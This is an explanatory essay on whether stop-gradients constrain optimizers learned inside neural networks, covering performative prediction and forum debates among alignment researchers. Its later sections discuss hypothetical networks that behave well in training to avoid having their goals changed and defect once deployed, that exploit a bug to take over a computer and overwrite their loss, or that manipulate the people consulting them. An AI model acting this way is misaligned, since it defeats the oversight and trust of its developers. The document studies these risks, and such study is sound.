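# Do stop-gradients in training bind optimizers that form inside a network?

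## What is a stop-gradient, and what is an inner optimizer?

A stop-gradient is an operation in the software that trains neural networks. It passes a value forward through a calculation unchanged, but treats that value as a constant when the software calculates how to adjust the network. AI safety researchers became interested in it because it looks like a way to train a system without rewarding some of its effects on the world. For instance, a traffic forecaster could be rewarded for forecasting better, but not for nudging the traffic towards its forecasts. Whether this works may depend on what kind of network training produces. Some networks might themselves search over possible outputs and pick the ones that do best by some internal standard, and that search could take into account effects that the training calculation left out.

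### Losses, gradients and the operator

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on some data (the forward pass) and computes a loss, a single number that is larger when the output is worse. The software then works backwards through the calculation to find, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) shows one such cycle in a few lines of code.

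The loss $x^2$ has a single parameter, $x$. At $x = 3$, its value is 9 and its derivative is $2x = 6$, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves $x$ from 3 to 2.4. If $x$ is placed inside a stop-gradient, written sg, before it is squared, the value is still 9, but the derivative is 0 and $x$ stays at 3. Both pairs of values and derivatives come from the documentation of JAX, a library that can compute derivatives. If the stop-gradient covers only one of the two factors, the loss is $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$. The software then treats the second factor as the constant 3, so the derivative is the slope of $3x$, which is 3.

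| Loss | Value at x = 3 | Computed derivative | x after one step of 0.1 | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x · x | 9 | 6 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| x · sg(x) | 9 | 3 | 2.7 | 7.29 |
| sg(x) · sg(x) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The middle row ends at 7.29, which is 2.7 × 2.7 rather than 2.7 × 3, because the stopped factor is constant only within one gradient calculation. The next forward pass recomputes it from the new $x$.

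*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a function of two copies of the parameters, $\mathcal{O}[\theta_1, \theta_2]$, where $\theta_1$ stands for the ordinary occurrences and $\theta_2$ for the stopped ones. Training uses the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ only, evaluated with both copies equal to the current parameters. The result is called a semi-gradient. It need not be the gradient of any loss, so it isn't obvious what such training converges to.

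People mostly use the operator when a network learns from its own estimates. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, a network may estimate how much reward will follow from each state it visits. One standard method, TD(0), moves the estimate for a state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the next state. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives an example with three parameters. The estimate is −0.1 for the earlier state and 0.1 for the next, and the reward is 1, so the target is 1.1, which is 1.2 above the earlier state's estimate. The full gradient gives an update in the direction (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). With a stop-gradient on the target, the direction is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2).

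With the full gradient, a step of 0.1 raises the earlier estimate to 0.14 and lowers the later one to −0.02. This closes part of the gap by lowering the target, although nothing that happened gave any reason to value the later state less. With the stop-gradient, the same step raises the earlier estimate much further, to 0.62. It also raises the later estimate to 0.58, but only as a side effect, because both estimates depend on the same three parameters.

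The route through the target is a blocked path, meaning one through which an output affects the loss but no gradient flows. Many blocked paths exist where nobody typed the stop-gradient operator, because automatic differentiation software can only differentiate through operations it has recorded. If drivers read a traffic forecast and change their route, the forecast affects its own loss through the drivers, but the traffic count enters the program as new data, which the gradient calculation treats as a constant. Questions about stop-gradients therefore also apply to ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns to match given answers.

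A path blocked by a stop-gradient still affects the loss. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training models to grade steps of reasoning, states that the stop-gradient in its method changes only the update, leaving the prediction, the value of the loss and the best attainable solutions the same. A developer who later chooses between networks by comparing their losses is therefore comparing numbers that include the blocked path's effect.

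### Freezing, blocking and limiting

A stop-gradient is weaker than it can sound. Developers can restrict a network in at least three ways that sound alike.

They can freeze parameters so that training does not change them. PyTorch's tutorial freezes all of a ready-made image classifier except the last layer, which it trains on ten new labels.

Stop-gradients can block one path through which a loss changes parameters, but the parameters can still change in other ways. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), for example, the model uses a set of weights to divide a training signal among its internal reasoning steps, and the method puts a stop-gradient on those weights. This removes only one loss's direct gradient through the weights. The part of the model that produces them still changes through other training objectives and through parameters it shares with the rest of the network.

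They can also limit what the network computes when it runs, for example by withholding an input or by choosing an architecture that can't do long calculations.

A stop-gradient blocks a path of credit during training. Developers sometimes use one to keep a loss from changing parameters that another loss trains, which can come close to freezing those parameters with respect to the first loss. But a stop-gradient does not limit what the network can compute. On the forward pass it returns its input unchanged, so deleting every stop-gradient from a finished network's code would not change any output. A forecaster trained with the path through the drivers blocked may still take in data about drivers, represent the fact that they read forecasts, and calculate what they will do next. Whether training would produce a forecaster that makes use of this is a separate and harder question.

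### Inner optimizers

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the parameters for ones with a low loss. The network could also contain an optimizer of its own, which would run a second search whenever the network runs. The standard account of this possibility is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Outward behaviour isn't enough to tell whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers, in general, aren't optimizers either, but a network that predicts the results of several plans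 and uses those predictions to choose among them is. Their concrete example is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system whose designers built a tree search into it. They suggest that training could in principle produce something similar without anyone building it in.

Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". "Inner optimizer" is a plainer name for the same thing. Its inner objective is the standard it uses to rank its options. The outer training process is whatever changes or selects the network's parameters, mainly gradient descent. An inner optimizer is the network itself, described by the algorithm it runs. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly reject the idea of a small agent somewhere inside the network, which the phrase "inner optimizer" can suggest.

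No one specifies the inner objective directly. Training keeps parameters whose outputs score well, and quite different objectives can produce the same outputs on the training data. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent trying to reach a door and an agent trying to reach something red would earn the same reward. They could behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger stressed in an interview on the podcast AXRP that no amount of watching behaviour on the training data can distinguish such cases. The network's objective then depends on the training process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to produce some networks rather than others that perform equally well.

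The inner objective may therefore differ both from the training loss and from the loss as the gradient calculation treats it, with some paths blocked. A stop-gradient changes how the outer process adjusts parameters, but it is not part of whatever criterion the inner search uses to rank options.

### Episodes and myopia

Much of the discussion uses the term "myopic", meaning short-sighted. An episode is the stretch of activity whose results count toward an output's score, such as a game of chess or a single question and its answer. Myopic training gives an output no credit for effects beyond its own step or episode. Myopic cognition is reasoning inside the model that gives no weight to effects beyond the current step or episode.

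Myopic training describes a training set-up, which anyone can check by reading the code, while myopic cognition describes what goes on in the network, which is much harder to check. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. It also distinguishes "reward", which the training environment gives out, from "utility", which the agent is internally trying to maximize.

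### What an output can affect

An output can have consequences of several kinds that training leaves uncredited, and the arguments about stop-gradients come out differently for each.

A traffic forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If it predicts a jam on the bridge, drivers go elsewhere and the jam never forms, whereas a forecast of moderate traffic might come true even after everyone has reacted to it. Here the effect occurs within the episode and changes the forecast's own score, so even a network that optimizes only today's score could benefit from it.

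A model's answers can change its later training data. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (commenting as evhub, 2019) described a model that learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. If the model looks ahead, it may do well to give the human a blank answer. This makes it a poor assistant and hurts its present answer, but it does better on later ones because it then has to predict only the human, rather than the human plus itself.

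It can also change which parameters the model has after the next update, and whether or how anyone deploys it. On AXRP, Hubinger imagined a maze-solver whose inner objective is to reach a green arrow, but which is trained with rewards for reaching the exit. If the network works out that it is in training, its best plan is to go to the exit during training, so that training doesn't change its objective, and to go for the arrows once deployed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the general point that a goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it, so an AI with a partly learned goal can have a reason to avoid further updates.

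Ordinary training does not differentiate through its own updates, so this last route is normally blocked too. But some meta-learning methods, which train a network to be quick to train, compute the loss after a gradient step and then differentiate through that step.

### Where the question came from

In a forum post, *Partial Agency* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote that he suspected three terms referred to the same phenomenon, in which a process optimizes through some channels of influence and ignores others. Hubinger had been using the term "myopia", Scott Garrabrant (one of his co-authors on the 2019 paper) had been using "stop-gradients", and Demski himself used "directionality".

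His example of a stop-gradient came from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. But a player's strategy affects the payoff both directly, through the moves it produces, and indirectly, because the other players know it and adjust. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a player gains from a reputation for driving straight on. The equilibrium calculation optimizes only the direct effect, much as if there were a stop-gradient on the indirect one. His example of directionality was belief. When beliefs and reality disagree, we want the beliefs to change, although changing reality would close the gap just as well.

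The three notions are not quite the same. Wei Dai objected in the comments that a predictor could ignore the future entirely and still tamper with the current question, for instance by altering the stored answer its output is compared with. Demski agreed that myopia may be the weaker condition.

Demski thought that training a predictor one instance at a time gives it little incentive to manipulate its data, since manipulation would disadvantage the parts of the network that did it while other parts shared the benefit. He did not take this as an argument against inner optimizers. He wrote that an inner optimizer could give myopic answers throughout training while having less myopic values, or could have myopic values very far from the intended ones. He listed as an open question what, if anything, partial agency implies about inner optimizers.

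## What does training settle on when one path of influence is cut?

A stop-gradient's effect on the outer training process is easier to work out than its effect on an inner optimizer, because in small cases we can write down the loss and its derivatives and see where gradient descent ends up. Researchers have done this most fully for oracles, which are AI systems that only make predictions, in cases where people hear the predictions and react to them.

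### One loss, two arguments

Suppose an oracle announces a probability $p$ that some event will happen. People act on the announcement, and the event then has probability $q = f(p)$, where the function $f$ describes their reaction. With squared error as the loss, the oracle loses $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Its expected loss is

$$L(p, q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

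The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for an inaccurate probability. The term $q(1-q)$ is the penalty for the event's uncertainty, and even a perfectly honest oracle incurs it. An oracle can reduce this second penalty only by making the event more predictable, which means pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1.

The announcement affects the loss directly, through $p$, and indirectly, through $q$. The full derivative therefore has two terms:

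$$\frac{d}{dp}L(p, f(p)) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,f'(p).$$

A stop-gradient on $f(p)$ deletes the term with $f'(p)$ and keeps the other term. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient in the same way for machine-learning models in general. Its loss takes two sets of parameters, one for the model being evaluated and one for the model that people were reacting to when they produced the data.

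Ordinary training on observed outcomes has the same effect. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the computed derivative of $(y-p)^2$ is $2(p-y)$, which averages to $2(p-q)$, the direct term. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, stress that this depends on differentiating the score of an outcome that has already happened. Policy gradients, which estimate how the average score changes with the announcement, would restore the missing term. A hyperparameter search that compares total scores would favour algorithms that exploit it.

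### A worked example

Let $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. If the oracle announces 0, the event has probability 0.3, and if it announces 1, the event has probability 0.8. The direct term is $2(p - 0.3 - 0.5p) = p - 0.6$, so gradient descent moves $p$ toward 0.6 from either side. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from $p = 0.2$ leads to 0.24, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Training settles at 0.6, where the announced probability equals the event's actual probability and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

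Substituting $f(p)$ into the loss before differentiating gives a different answer. The squares cancel, and the full expected loss is $0.30 - 0.10p$, which decreases all the way to $p = 1$.

| Announced p | True probability | Expected loss | Direct term | Term through the reaction | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
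| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

An oracle that reports certainty overstates the event's probability by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to its loss. But the report also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss due to uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16. Its total loss is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.24 for an accurate report.

If training starts at $p = 1$, the stop-gradient update moves the announcement down towards 0.6, and the expected loss rises at every step, from 0.20 to 0.24. So gradient descent with a blocked path can steadily increase the measured loss even when it is working correctly. With the event's probability held at 0.8, an announcement slightly below 1 would score better, but the update leaves out the effect of the lower announcement on that probability.

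The exact cancellation occurs only when the slope is 0.5, and a weaker reaction gives a much smaller distortion. With $f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p$, honest training still settles at 0.6, while the full loss is lowest at about 0.63, where the true probability is about 0.61. Logarithmic loss, which developers use to train language models, also reduces the distortion because it penalizes confident mistakes far more. In the original example, it lowers the best-scoring announcement from 1 to about 0.82, where the true probability is about 0.71.

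### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these two end points their usual names. They considered any model with parameters $\theta$ whose deployment changes the distribution of the data, and wrote $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it itself brings about:

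$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would bring about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The formulas differ only in whether the distribution changes during the search. For stability, it stays fixed, as it does behind a stop-gradient. In the worked example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is the performative optimum.

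Game theory makes a similar distinction between Nash equilibria, Demski's example of a stop-gradient, and Stackelberg equilibria. Treutlein and Hudson turn the oracle's situation into a game in which one player picks $p$ to get a good score given $q$, while the other picks $q$ to match $f(p)$. The Nash equilibria of this game are the stable predictions. At $p = q = 0.6$, the first player would not gain by announcing 1, because $q$ would stay at 0.6 and the loss would rise to 0.40. In a Stackelberg game, the first player commits to $p$ and can count on the other's response, so announcing 1 gives the real loss of 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues had already identified performative optima with Stackelberg equilibria.

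Much of the machine-learning literature treats the stable point as second best. If a bank's lending model changes how applicants behave, the bank presumably wants the lowest loss after they have changed. Izzo and colleagues give an example in which the stable point performs poorly. The loss is $z\theta$, and the average of $z$ is $a_0 + a_1\theta$. With $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 2$, the stable point is $\theta = -0.5$, where the expected loss is 0. The optimum is $\theta = -0.25$, where the expected loss is $-0.125$. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also argue for seeking the optimum directly, and give conditions under which the full loss is convex, so that a downhill search can find its minimum.

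For an oracle, by contrast, the stable point is plausibly preferable to the performative optimum. People consult an oracle to learn what will happen, and at the performative optimum in the worked example it would report that an event with probability 0.8 is certain. Only the stable point is honest by the definition in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which requires a prediction to match what the predictor believes after taking the prediction's own effect into account.

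### Stable predictions are fixed points

A fixed-point prediction is one that is still accurate after the world has reacted to it, so that $f(p) = p$. Treutlein and Hudson show that if the loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Squared error and logarithmic loss both qualify.

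To prove this, suppose $p^*$ is a fixed point. The event then has probability $p^*$, and with that probability held constant, no announcement scores better than $p^*$. Conversely, suppose $p^*$ is the best announcement when the probability is held at $f(p^*)$. Strict propriety then implies that $p^* = f(p^*)$. Propriety is normally defined for events that the forecaster can't affect, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. A stop-gradient in effect restores this assumption within each update, even though the forecaster can affect the event in reality.

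Whether training reaches a fixed point depends on how strongly people react to the announcement. For a smooth, strictly proper rule, the stop-gradient update is a positive factor times $f(p) - p$, so it always moves the announcement towards the current true probability. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to a fixed point $p^*$ from nearby if the slope $f'(p^*)$ is below 1 and the positive factor doesn't vanish there. If the slope is above 1, raising the announcement raises the true probability by even more, so each step widens the gap between them.

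Gradient steps converge locally however negative the slope is, provided they are small enough. Full retraining moves directly to the best announcement for the latest data, and it converges locally only if the slope is between −1 and 1. Suppose the fixed point is 0.5 and the slope there is −2. Announcing 0.51 produces a true probability of 0.48, and announcing 0.48 next produces 0.54, so the error doubles each time. A gradient step of size 0.1 on squared error would instead move the announcement from 0.51 to 0.504.

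At least one fixed point exists if the reaction is continuous, but there may be none if it jumps suddenly. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case that can be read as a traffic forecast. If the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, everyone avoids the bridge and there is no jam. If it is lower, everyone takes the bridge and a jam forms. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and full retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

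Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same result holds without gradients, for learners that compare their record with the best predictions for the outcomes that actually occurred. Such a learner's average shortfall from those predictions goes to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. The comparison doesn't include what would have occurred had the learner predicted something else, so it too holds the world's reaction fixed.

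### Why a better scoring rule isn't enough

Oesterheld and colleagues show that choosing a scoring rule to make the performative optimum honest mostly fails as a substitute for the stop-gradient. For every strictly proper rule, there are reactions with a single fixed point, and slopes everywhere below 1, for which some other announcement scores better than the fixed point. Such failures are not rare. For smooth reactions from a broad random family, the probability that a best-scoring announcement strictly between the extremes is also a fixed point is zero.

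With only two outcomes, a specially built rule can bring the best-scoring announcement as close to the truth as one wants, but it must then penalize the same small misstatement exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. For weak reactions, every proper rule leaves a worst-case error that grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

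They also simulated predictions over five outcomes, using the quadratic score and 948 randomly generated linear reactions. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring prediction's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. These are toy reactions, so the result is weak evidence about real forecasts, but it suggests that the gap isn't confined to contrived cases. Cutting the path improves honesty in a way that adjusting the score can't.

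### When training fails to settle

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data do not react too strongly to the model. Convergence is guaranteed when $\rho < 1$, where $\rho$ is the sensitivity of the data multiplied by $\beta/\gamma$. Here $\beta$ bounds how abruptly the gradient of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. In the worked example, where the oracle announces a single number, $\rho$ is 0.5, the slope of the reaction.

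Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once $\rho$ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding Nash equilibria in general games, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm for its hardest problems. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. It is a worst-case result, though, and in one dimension a stable point is easy to find. We can therefore expect training with the path blocked to settle at a fixed point when reactions to the model are weak or well-behaved, but we should not assume it will for a large model that many people are responding to.

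Some of the difficulty comes from the retraining method. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds, instead of only the latest batch, leads to stable points for a broader class of problems. Limited data cause a separate problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In a worst case it considers, the people in the training sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so an oracle could reach a fixed point on its existing users and be badly wrong about everyone else.

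Reaching the optimum usually takes more information than reaching a stable point. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that checking a model for stability requires only the data that the model brings about, while checking it for optimality requires knowing what data every alternative model would have brought about. In the oracle example, a developer can confirm that 0.6 is stable by announcing it many times and counting how often the event happens, but confirming that 1 is optimal requires knowing $f$. That knowledge isn't always hard to get. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm estimates the missing term by comparing the data that followed successive versions of the model, under assumptions about the form of the distribution. An inner optimizer with a good model of how people react might have the same information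 without such a procedure.

### Accurate and harmful

At a fixed point the prediction is accurate, but the predicted outcome may be bad. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and their assumed reaction has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The slope of the reaction at 60% is above 1, so training moves away from that point. If the prediction starts a little below 60%, the stop-gradient update carries it down to 10%, and if it starts a little above, up to 90%. Both end points have the same expected squared error, 0.09, but a 90% chance of a run is much worse for the bank's customers than a 10% chance.

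Training on the full loss gives a worse result here. The loss is lowest when the AI announces a run with certainty, which makes the true probability about 95% and the expected loss about 0.05. Training would therefore favor the panic, because it is easier to predict than the calm outcome. With the stop-gradient, chance determines which outcome training settles on. Treutlein and Hudson make roughly this case for stop-gradients in oracles that can influence the world. The reports are accurate, and nothing selects the fixed point in pursuit of a goal. They think it safer still to ask an oracle only about things it can't influence.

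*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a less dramatic example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to reduce overtreatment in end-stage cancer, so it reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it helped. They die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better. Retraining would lower the predicted survival of the untreated patients, so they would remain untreated and the harmful policy would be stable.

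A strong reaction can also leave the fixed point with little connection to anything outside the loop. If $f(p) = a + bp$, the fixed point is $a/(1-b)$. With $b = 0.9$, raising $a$ from 0.05 to 0.09 moves the fixed point from 0.5 to 0.9. The oracle's prediction would be correct in both cases, but most of the predicted value would come from the effect of announcing it.

### From the update to the trained model

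All these results concern only the direction in which training pushes an output on the cases that training covers. Treutlein and Hudson write that even if training sets the right incentives on its examples, "the learned model may be optimizing a different objective when generalizing to new predictions".

Predictions cannot change outcomes in historical data, so the reaction is flat, and Perdomo and colleagues note that stable and optimal models then coincide. A network that matches its predictions to its beliefs and one that seeks the best expected score would get the same loss on every training example. But if both made predictions for people who react as in the worked example, and both had an accurate model of that reaction, one could announce 0.6 and the other 1.

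## Can a network model and value a consequence its training ignored?

An oracle that announces 1 is exploiting a route that its training never credited. The argument that training could produce one anyway is scattered across several forum posts, and it comes down to four premises:

1. A stop-gradient leaves the forward computation unchanged.
2. Accurate prediction can reward a model of the world that includes how people and systems react to outputs.
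3. Training scores outputs, so inner objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data get the same loss.
4. Such objectives can lead to different outputs once the outputs have effects.

If all four premises hold, training with a path blocked can produce an inner optimizer that chooses its outputs for their effects along that path. Premise 1 follows from the definition of the operator, and premise 3 from the definition of a loss. One example is enough to establish premise 4. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and much of the disagreement is about it. The premises don't establish how likely training is to produce such an objective.

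### Representing, predicting and valuing

A network represents a consequence if its internal state carries information about it. For example, a traffic forecaster might encode the fact that drivers read forecasts. A network predicts the consequence if it works out what would follow from a particular output, whether or not it goes on to produce that output. It values the consequence if, other things being equal, it selects outputs that bring the consequence about over outputs that don't.

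By premise 1, a stop-gradient rules out none of these. Premise 2 is a reason to expect the network to represent and predict the consequence. By premise 3, the training loss may not determine what the network values, and this matters because of premise 4.

Suppose an oracle learns from historical records of an event that happened 45% of the time, regardless of the forecast. If it announces probability $p$, its expected loss is $(p-0.45)^2 + 0.2475$. The announcement doesn't affect the second term, so an oracle that optimizes for matching its belief and one that optimizes for the best score both announce 0.45. Now suppose people start to consult the oracle, and their reaction makes the event's probability $0.3 + 0.5p$, as in the earlier example. The table also includes an oracle that has no model of the reaction and keeps announcing the historical rate.

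| How the oracle chooses | Announcement on historical data | Announcement once people react | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the historical rate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| Matches its own belief | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Seeks the best expected score | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The honest oracle has to solve $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$ to reach 0.6 without trial and error, and this requires the same model of the reaction that the score-seeker uses. The two oracles represent and predict the same things and differ only in what they value. A developer could keep the network from learning how people react, but would then get the oracle in the top row, whose forecast is off by 0.075.

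But a network doesn't always need such a model to be accurate. If the oracle faces the same reaction every time, stop-gradient training alone will move its announcement to 0.6, and the network only has to store that number. A general model of reactions becomes useful when reactions vary from question to question, as they would for an oracle that people consult about bank runs, elections and traffic.

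Premise 3 also no longer protects the score-seeker once reactions appear in the training data. The data would then show that an announcement of 1 is too high, and the update would lower it. This might or might not remove the objective behind the announcement, depending on how training goes.

### An objective that points at the computer's memory

The goal "get the best score" can also be more literal than in the oracle example. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai described a network, trained by supervised learning, whose inner objective is to minimize the number in the memory location that holds the loss. For a long time the network can lower that number only by answering well, so it gives good answers to a very wide range of questions. But once its model of the world is good enough, it might find an output that triggers a bug in the code that processes its answers. It could then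 take over the computer and overwrite the number.

Gradients don't flow through the bug either, even without a stop-gradient, because the program's loss formula has no term for tampering with memory.

Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised if an inner optimizer did this. He expected inner objectives to be simple, fast to evaluate and easy to state in terms of the network's inputs. He compared this to evolution, which produced animals that avoid pain rather than animals that explicitly care about spreading their DNA. Caring about DNA requires a complicated model of the world before the goal can be specified, and so does caring about a particular location in a computer's memory. He made an exception for networks that deceive their trainers, which he regarded as a separate problem.

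Dai answered that the simpler objectives wouldn't score as well if the training data were diverse enough. He asked whether continued training with enough computing power wouldn't eventually find the objective that tracks the loss exactly. He thought something else might well happen first, such as training producing a deceptive network.

Another commenter suggested how the objective could change gradually. Suppose the network starts out aiming to answer our questions accurately. As it learns more, it forms a second concept, the contents of the memory location that stores the correct answer. The two always agree, so the network links them, and its goal may shift partly or wholly to the second. If some of the stored answers are instead wrong, the second concept fits the training signal better than the first.

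Dai's answer works only where the two objectives lead to different outputs in training. Where the outputs are the same, the loss can't favor either objective, and Hubinger's point about simplicity may decide which one the network learns. Errors in the stored answers create a difference, but a network can also fit those errors by learning which mistakes human labellers tend to make, and that requires no concept of computer memory. So the case illustrates well what a stop-gradient fails to exclude, but it is a fairly weak prediction of what training will produce.

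### Does a predictor need to know that its outputs have effects?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the main argument against premise 2 in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He pointed out that most predictors learn from answers that are already fixed. When the language model GPT-3 guessed the next word of a document during training, someone had probably written that word years before. Byrnes calls this "postdiction". The guess can't change the answer, so training doesn't reward attempts to change it.

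He thinks backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, adds some protection against tampering. His example is row-hammer, a hardware flaw in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss that the program specifies for parameters $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ the value actually stored in memory. The two differ only when running the network corrupts the hardware. Backpropagation computes the gradient of $f$, so if a network happened to lower $F$ without lowering $f$, further training would be as likely to remove that behaviour as to keep it. Trial-and-error training compares values of $F$, so it would keep the behaviour and improve it.

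Byrnes expects predictors to contain inner optimizers, since a network might search over several ways of processing its data and pick the most promising. He thinks this is harmless as long as no step in the calculation becomes more likely because of its anticipated effects on the outside world. While that holds, an inner search that uses a poor criterion leads to bad predictions rather than manipulation. To become dangerous, the network would have to start treating the outside effects of its own processing as relevant, and he sees "no incentive whatsoever" for a learner with locked-in answers to develop any such concept.

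He called this a hunch and gave a counterexample. Some people who suspect that we live in a simulation try to influence whoever is running it, although nothing trained them to. They already chose actions for their consequences, and they extended that habit to a new, larger picture of the world.

However, a network could have the concept without using it. Byrnes imagined feeding a predictor's own activations back to it as additional things to predict. The predictor might learn an accurate model of itself and still treat each activation as one more target, without trying to make the next one easier to predict. This example of representing and predicting without valuing suggests that the stronger part of his argument concerns valuing. A network trained on enough text will probably learn that forecasts can change what people do, because people write about it, but that doesn't mean it will choose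 its own outputs accordingly.

Hubinger replied that he expected deception mainly because a deceptive network might be simpler than the alternatives, so training could find one without any incentive for deception. Byrnes found this plausible for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot's task requires planning in the real world, and the simplest capable network may be one that plans towards some very simple goal and behaves well in training as a means to it. But a predictor's task doesn't require such planning, so he expected a predictor without it to be simpler than a deceptive one. They ended by disagreeing over whether planning adds little complexity to a network that already has abilities prediction does need, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger thought so, while Byrnes leaned the other way without much confidence.

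This disagreement matters most for systems trained only on prediction. Developers now often train language models further with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward planning, and Byrnes's reply is much less helpful for those models.

People can also reopen the path by acting on a predictor's outputs. In another of Byrnes's examples, traders secretly read a model's predictions of stock prices. When the model repeatedly predicts a rise, they buy the stock, which raises the price. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a fall therefore fail more often than its predictions of a rise, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Each outcome is already fixed when the model updates on it, yet its predictions drift towards self-fulfilling prophecies.

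One of his remedies is to tell the model what the traders have read, so it can learn the real reason for the rise. But this works by giving the network a model of how people react to its outputs, which is what premise 2 describes. So Byrnes's objection is strong for a predictor whose outputs never affect its data, but weak for an oracle that people consult and then retrain on the results.

### From general ability to caring about outcomes

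The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a capable predictor may come to value its effects even if training never rewarded them. It defines a consequentialist as a system that pursues its objective through a large space of possible actions and ignores no route to it.

The post describes a system trained to predict the input from a camera. The most accurate policy is to seize the camera and make it show nothing forever. A designer could instead ask the system to predict what the camera would have shown if the system had output nothing. This removes the reward for influencing the camera through predictions, but the system might still affect the world in other ways, for instance by hacking its own hardware. The designer could then train the system by gradient descent on a fixed data set and never act on its outputs during training. Manipulation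 would never succeed in training, so perhaps the network would never learn it.

The post argues that a general predictor makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and when to stop thinking, and that training has shaped all of them to serve the objective. When the network becomes capable enough to hack its hardware or manipulate its users, it would naturally generalize by using these new abilities for the same purpose. The post grants that this doesn't necessarily follow, but suggests assuming it unless we know better.

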